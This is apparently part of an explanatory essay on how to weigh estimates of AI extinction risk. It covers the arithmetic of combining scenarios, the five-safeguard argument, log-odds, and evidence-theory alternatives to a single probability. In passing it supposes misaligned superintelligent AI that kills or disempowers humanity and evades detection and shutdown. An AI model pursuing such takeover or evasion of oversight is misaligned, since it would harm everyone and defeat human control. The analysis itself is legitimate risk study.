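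He accepts that doubts about a model should lower a very high estimate, and illustrates this with numbers that he says aren't his own, though his reasoning is similar and he doesn't personally put the risk above 90%. In the example, almost every concrete scenario he can imagine ends in extinction, so the risk within the model is 99%. The model is almost certainly wrong, and although most surprises would make things worse, some could help, such as more regulation, faster progress in safety research or wider concern among AI researchers. Each of these is unlikely, but together they might have a 10% chance of saving us, which brings the overall estimate down to 90%.

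How much weight the alternatives need for this depends on how dangerous they are.

| Average risk in the alternatives | Weight needed to lower 99% to 90% |
|---|---|
| 0% | 9.1% |
| 50% | 18.4% |
| 80% | 47.4% |
| 90% | 100% |

Someone who puts the risk at 90% can therefore think her model is almost as likely to be wrong as right, provided she still expects an 80% risk if it is wrong. If she thinks it is 95% likely to be wrong, the alternatives must have an average risk of 89.5%. Nearly all of her 90% then comes from the alternatives rather than from her model's 99%, so she has to defend the 89.5%.

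One commenter on Langosco's post couldn't see how anyone could conclude that failure is the default outcome without a model. Langosco agreed that the conclusion needs detailed reasons, which he had left to other writers. Another commenter compared AI to a bomb made from a chemical that nobody has yet produced. The doubt is whether anyone can make or store the chemical and whether it would react, rather than how easy the bomb would be to defuse. Similarly, godlike AI may be impossible, people may not build it, or it may do nothing harmful.

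Surprises of that kind would help, unlike most surprises about how a dangerous system behaves. Langosco's argument therefore justifies a high risk estimate in only some of the alternatives.

He also cites the people who said in February 2020 that covid would very probably be a disaster. They got many details wrong, but the details didn't matter much. This shows that people can sometimes be confident about a novel disaster, but the virus was already spreading by then, and epidemiologists understood how epidemics grow. There is no comparable agreement about how superintelligent AI would behave.

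### Five chances to stop

*Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, a critical review by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, tries to supply the concrete reasons that Langosco asks for. It argues that misaligned AI, meaning AI with aims that conflict with ours, would cause a catastrophe only if five possible safeguards all failed. People might never build superintelligent agents. Current training methods might make them safe by default. Researchers might find a better way to align them. A serious accident might lead governments to ban them. Even a hostile superintelligence might be unable to kill or disempower everyone.

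The blogger puts the five safeguards' chances of failure at 90%, 30%, 30%, roughly 50% and 80%, each assuming the others have failed, and gives a 2.6% chance that all five fail. (Exactly 50% for the fourth would make it 3.2%.) Even if each safeguard had a 90% chance of failing, the chance that all five fail would be only 59%.

A commenter objected that the failures are correlated, so their probabilities should not be multiplied as if they were independent. Multiplying is correct if each probability assumes the earlier failures. But people can easily judge each safeguard separately and forget that earlier failures are evidence that the world is more dangerous. Suppose there is a 90% chance that all five safeguards fail and a 10% chance that all five work. Each safeguard then has a 90% chance of failing, and multiplying those five probabilities gives 59%, although the chance that all five fail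 is 90%.

Correlation can't raise the total any further. The five safeguards can't all fail more often than any one of them does, so a single safeguard with a 10% chance of working caps the risk at 90%, just as a benign scenario would. For the risk to reach 95%, each safeguard would need to fail about 99% of the time, given that the earlier ones had failed.

Some pessimists reject this way of dividing up the problem because they think there are many routes to catastrophe and few to survival. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has argued that Carlsmith's similar chain of steps is biased. Sempere's *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk* (2023) describes social pressure to accept this argument outright. He suggests that the principled answer might be to split some probability between the chain and a model with many routes to catastrophe, though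 he leans towards the chain.

Splitting it brings back the ceiling. If a model with many routes to catastrophe gives a probability of 99% and Carlsmith's chain gives 10%, someone whose overall estimate is 95% can put at most 4.5% weight on the chain.

### Who is near-certain, and of what?

Yampolskiy's 99.99% is the highest estimate given at the beginning of this reference. It leaves one chance in 10,000 of survival across all scenarios, so a scenario with a 5% risk could have a weight of at most about one in 9,500.

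It is harder to say what Yudkowsky and Soares believe. Shendruk lists Yudkowsky above 95%, but the thesis of his book with Soares is conditional. Soares told Yascha Mounk of Persuasion that the title refers to what happens if anyone builds artificial superintelligence. *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, a reply to the review, argues that the book defends this claim about the world, not the claim that readers should be more than 90% confident of it. The review's description of Yudkowsky and Soares as "99.9% sure" is the blogger's paraphrase, not a figure they gave.

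Soares's prediction is conditional, which leaves room for hope. Jon Bateman, who interviewed him for the Carnegie Endowment, summarised Soares's view as extinction unless countries quickly agree to a binding freeze on most advanced AI research. Suppose the risk is 99% if someone builds superintelligence and zero if nobody does. The overall risk is then 89% if the chance that someone builds it is 90%, and about 50% if that chance is 50%. An overall estimate of 95% would require a 96% chance that someone builds it.

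Soares has also made a claim without this condition. In RNZ's *Feature interview* (2025), he called it a good bet that someone born today is more likely to die from something AI does than to finish high school. This is much weaker than a claim of 95%, because any probability of death from AI above 50% would be enough if those were the only two outcomes.

Yudkowsky has sounded gloomier about people's chances of making AI safe. In a 2022 post on "death with dignity", which he published on April Fool's Day, ostensibly as a joke, he called it "obvious at this point that humanity isn't going to solve the alignment problem" (quoted in Kraus, 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). Kraus thinks the book's conclusion depends on questions it leaves open.

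Making the prediction conditional on someone building superintelligence doesn't answer the argument from the ceiling, because rival scenarios remain. In one, the usual training methods turn out to be good enough. Bentham's Bulldog gives this scenario about a 70% chance and thinks Yudkowsky and Soares give it about zero. If it had even a 5% chance and people were safe whenever it happened, the conditional risk could not exceed 95%.

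*Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, a post on LessWrong, recommends separate estimates for the risk if superintelligence is built soon with present techniques and for the overall risk. One commenter replied that the builders of superintelligence will use the techniques of their own time, so the first estimate could greatly overstate the danger. Yudkowsky dislikes p(doom) and would rather ask people what minimum policy they think would prevent extinction.

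### Would log-odds remove the ceiling?

In the three-scenario example, averaging log-odds would raise the estimate from 88.7% to 97.4%. That would leave a 2.6% chance of survival, which contradicts the person's own inputs, since they imply a 6% chance of survival through the middling scenario alone. To hold 97.4% consistently, she would have to change her inputs until averaging probabilities also gave 97.4%.

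There is no sign that any well-known pessimist relies on averaging log-odds. Langosco's sketch fits the linear rule. If alternatives with a 50% risk get a weight of 18.4%, linear averaging lowers 99% to 90%, while averaging log-odds lowers it only to 97.7%. If the alternatives had no risk, averaging log-odds would give zero. Yudkowsky has described some estimates as "pretty rough log-odds", but he was talking about how to express intuitions and added that he doesn't force his mind to think in those terms.

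Log-odds do help explain Langosco's argument that 90% isn't much harder to justify than 30%, because someone who starts near zero needs most of her evidence just to get to 30%. Starting from 0.1%, she would need evidence that favours catastrophe by 428 to 1 to reach 30%, and then only another 21 to 1 to reach 90%. This argument uses Bayes' rule correctly and is compatible with averaging probabilities across scenarios. But it doesn't make near-certainty easy to reach, because going from 90% to 99.9% would take a further 111 to 1.

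### The floor under near-zero estimates

The floor on a linear pool constrains very low estimates in the same way. LeCun's estimate of less than 0.01% is about as hard to justify as Yampolskiy's 99.99%. For the combined estimate to stay below 0.01%, a scenario with a 99% risk can have a weight of at most one in 9,900.

Bentham's Bulldog accepts that a small weight on a high estimate pulls a low one up. In the blogger's example, someone who starts with an estimate of 1% begins to doubt it. She keeps 90% of her weight on 1%, but moves 2% to an estimate of 30% and 8% to an estimate of zero. Her overall estimate rises to 1.5%, even though she thinks zero is four times as likely to be right as 30%.

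The same arithmetic makes the blogger's own 2.6% estimate for misaligned AI look low. (The review gives perhaps another 8% to AI causing extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways.) The review lists several much higher estimates, including Carl Shulman's 20%, and the blogger wonders about being 10 to 1 confident that Shulman's figure is unreasonable. At those odds, the 1-in-11 chance that Shulman is right contributes 1.8 percentage points, so the average risk in all other cases would have to be below 1% for the total to be 2.6%.

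The blogger is wary of deferring to these people because doing so on other existential risks would have worked out badly, which is a reason to give them less weight. But the reply to the review is right that uncertainty counts against extreme confidence in either direction, and that includes an estimate of 2.6%, which is as far from 50% as 97.4% is.

*On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* objects to assuming that an unprecedented disaster must have at least a 1% or 5% chance because one that was orders of magnitude smaller has happened before.

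The philosopher David Thorstad objects more generally that people often defend bold claims about the future by saying that such claims surely deserve at least a small probability, and that a small probability is enough when the stakes are enormous. He calls this the "nontrivial probability gambit". His main example is the claim that existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there for a very long time.

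Thorstad points out that anyone can invent more such claims. His own example is the "time of carols", in which everyone in the future must listen to Christmas carols for ever. Because most of these futures exclude one another, no more than a hundred of them can have a probability of 1%, and nearly all must have far less. He wants direct arguments that a claim is plausible before anyone gives it a weight.

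Richard Yetter Chappell, one of the philosophers he criticises, replies that his own 1% figure only illustrated how expected value works. He adds that people disagree about which claims are implausible to begin with, so it is unfair to demand arguments from only one side.

A reader of that exchange gave an example of how small weights on wrong answers can badly distort an average. The force of gravity varies with distance to the power of −2. Suppose some seven-year-olds have to choose between −2, −20 and −200 for the exponent. Even if each wrong answer gets a weight of only 3.3%, the average is about −9.2.

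Thorstad's objection applies to weights on both grim and benign scenarios. It is strongest against detailed stories, such as AI killing everyone in a particular way or a particular treaty saving us. A category that covers many stories can deserve much more weight. Langosco gets his 10% chance of good surprises by adding up many unlikely ones, and a moderate can do the same. But each then has to argue that the category contains enough plausible stories.

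### When the weights themselves are unknown

Perhaps no one can defend a precise weight, and so no one can defend a precise total. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, think the main obstacle comes earlier, because analysts can't yet list the catastrophes they might assign probabilities to. They propose systematically inventing and refining catastrophic scenarios before trying to quantify them.

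In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) raises the same problem for ways of surviving. He discusses a model with four of them: AI stops improving, people ban the research, AI has safe goals, or people can detect and disable dangerous systems. If each has a 50% chance of working when the earlier ones fail, the risk is 6.25%. Adding a 50% chance of survival in some way that nobody has thought of halves the risk to about 3.1%. If there are four of these unknown ways, each with a 50% chance, the risk falls to 0.39%.

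Grossi concludes that we probably can't give the risk a number or even a range without making assumptions about the unknown. This goes a little too far. If the first four probabilities are right, extra ways of surviving can only reduce the risk, so it must be between zero and 6.25%. But he also warns that unknown factors could interact with the known ones, in which case those four probabilities might be wrong. The case against near-certain estimates is simpler, since a 5% chance of surviving in an unforeseen way keeps the risk from exceeding 95%.

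*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* argues that more evidence may not settle the weights either, because rival theories can explain the history of AI equally well. People may even draw opposite conclusions from the same event. For example, if an AI system finds many unknown security holes, one person may conclude that AI is getting out of control, while another expects the discovery to prompt useful regulation. The essay proposes that people who disagree choose an observable warning sign and agree beforehand on what it would show.

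It overstates the problem by claiming that even a thousand years of safe AI would leave people's starting probabilities unchanged. If someone built superintelligence and humanity was still thriving a century later, that would be strong evidence against the claim that everyone dies if anyone builds it. But this evidence would arrive only after the decision to build superintelligence.

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn 2026), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes using two numbers instead of one probability. "Belief" is the strength of the evidence that something will happen. "Plausibility" is what remains after subtracting the strength of the evidence that it won't. Suppose you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. Your Belief that you will roll a star is 1/6, because you know of only one star. The Plausibility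 is 4/6, because all three hidden sides might have stars too. If you had to give one probability, you might say 1/3, the share of stars among the sides you have seen.

The gap between Belief and Plausibility measures ignorance, which a single probability may not show. Lohn converts the evidence into a probability with the formula C/(C + N), where C is the strength of the evidence for catastrophe and N is the strength of the evidence against it.

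| Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Probability by Lohn's formula | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 0.099 | 0.001 | 0.9 | 99% | 9.9% | 99.9% |

The second person has little evidence, but almost all of it points to catastrophe. The formula gives her the same 99% as the first person because it leaves out what she doesn't know. If it split her ignorance evenly between the two outcomes, it would give about 55%.

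The difference also matters when people combine expert opinions. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the remaining 85% and 80% are ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%, because both support catastrophe and neither offers evidence against it. If the remainder is instead certainty that there will be no catastrophe, one standard method gives a combined Belief of 4.2%.

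Lohn doesn't claim that these numbers would be more accurate than probabilities. He thinks policymakers should keep asking for probabilities, but should also ask how strong the evidence is on each side.

Someone who prefers to stay with probabilities can express her doubts by giving a range for each weight, which produces a range for the total under the linear rule. The next table varies the weight on the grim scenario in the three-scenario example and keeps the middling scenario at three times the weight of the mild one.

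| Weight on the grim scenario | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| 50% | 73.3% |
| 60% | 78.4% |
| 80% | 88.7% |
| 95% | 96.4% |
| 100% | 99% |

If she thinks any weight from 60% to 95% on the grim scenario is reasonable, her overall risk is between 78% and 96%. If she also thinks the average risk in the other two scenarios could be anywhere from 20% to 80%, the range widens to between 67% and 98%, which still excludes 99%. Because the risk in the grim scenario is itself 99%, the range could reach 99% only if she also thought it reasonable to give the other two scenarios no weight, or to consider them just as deadly.
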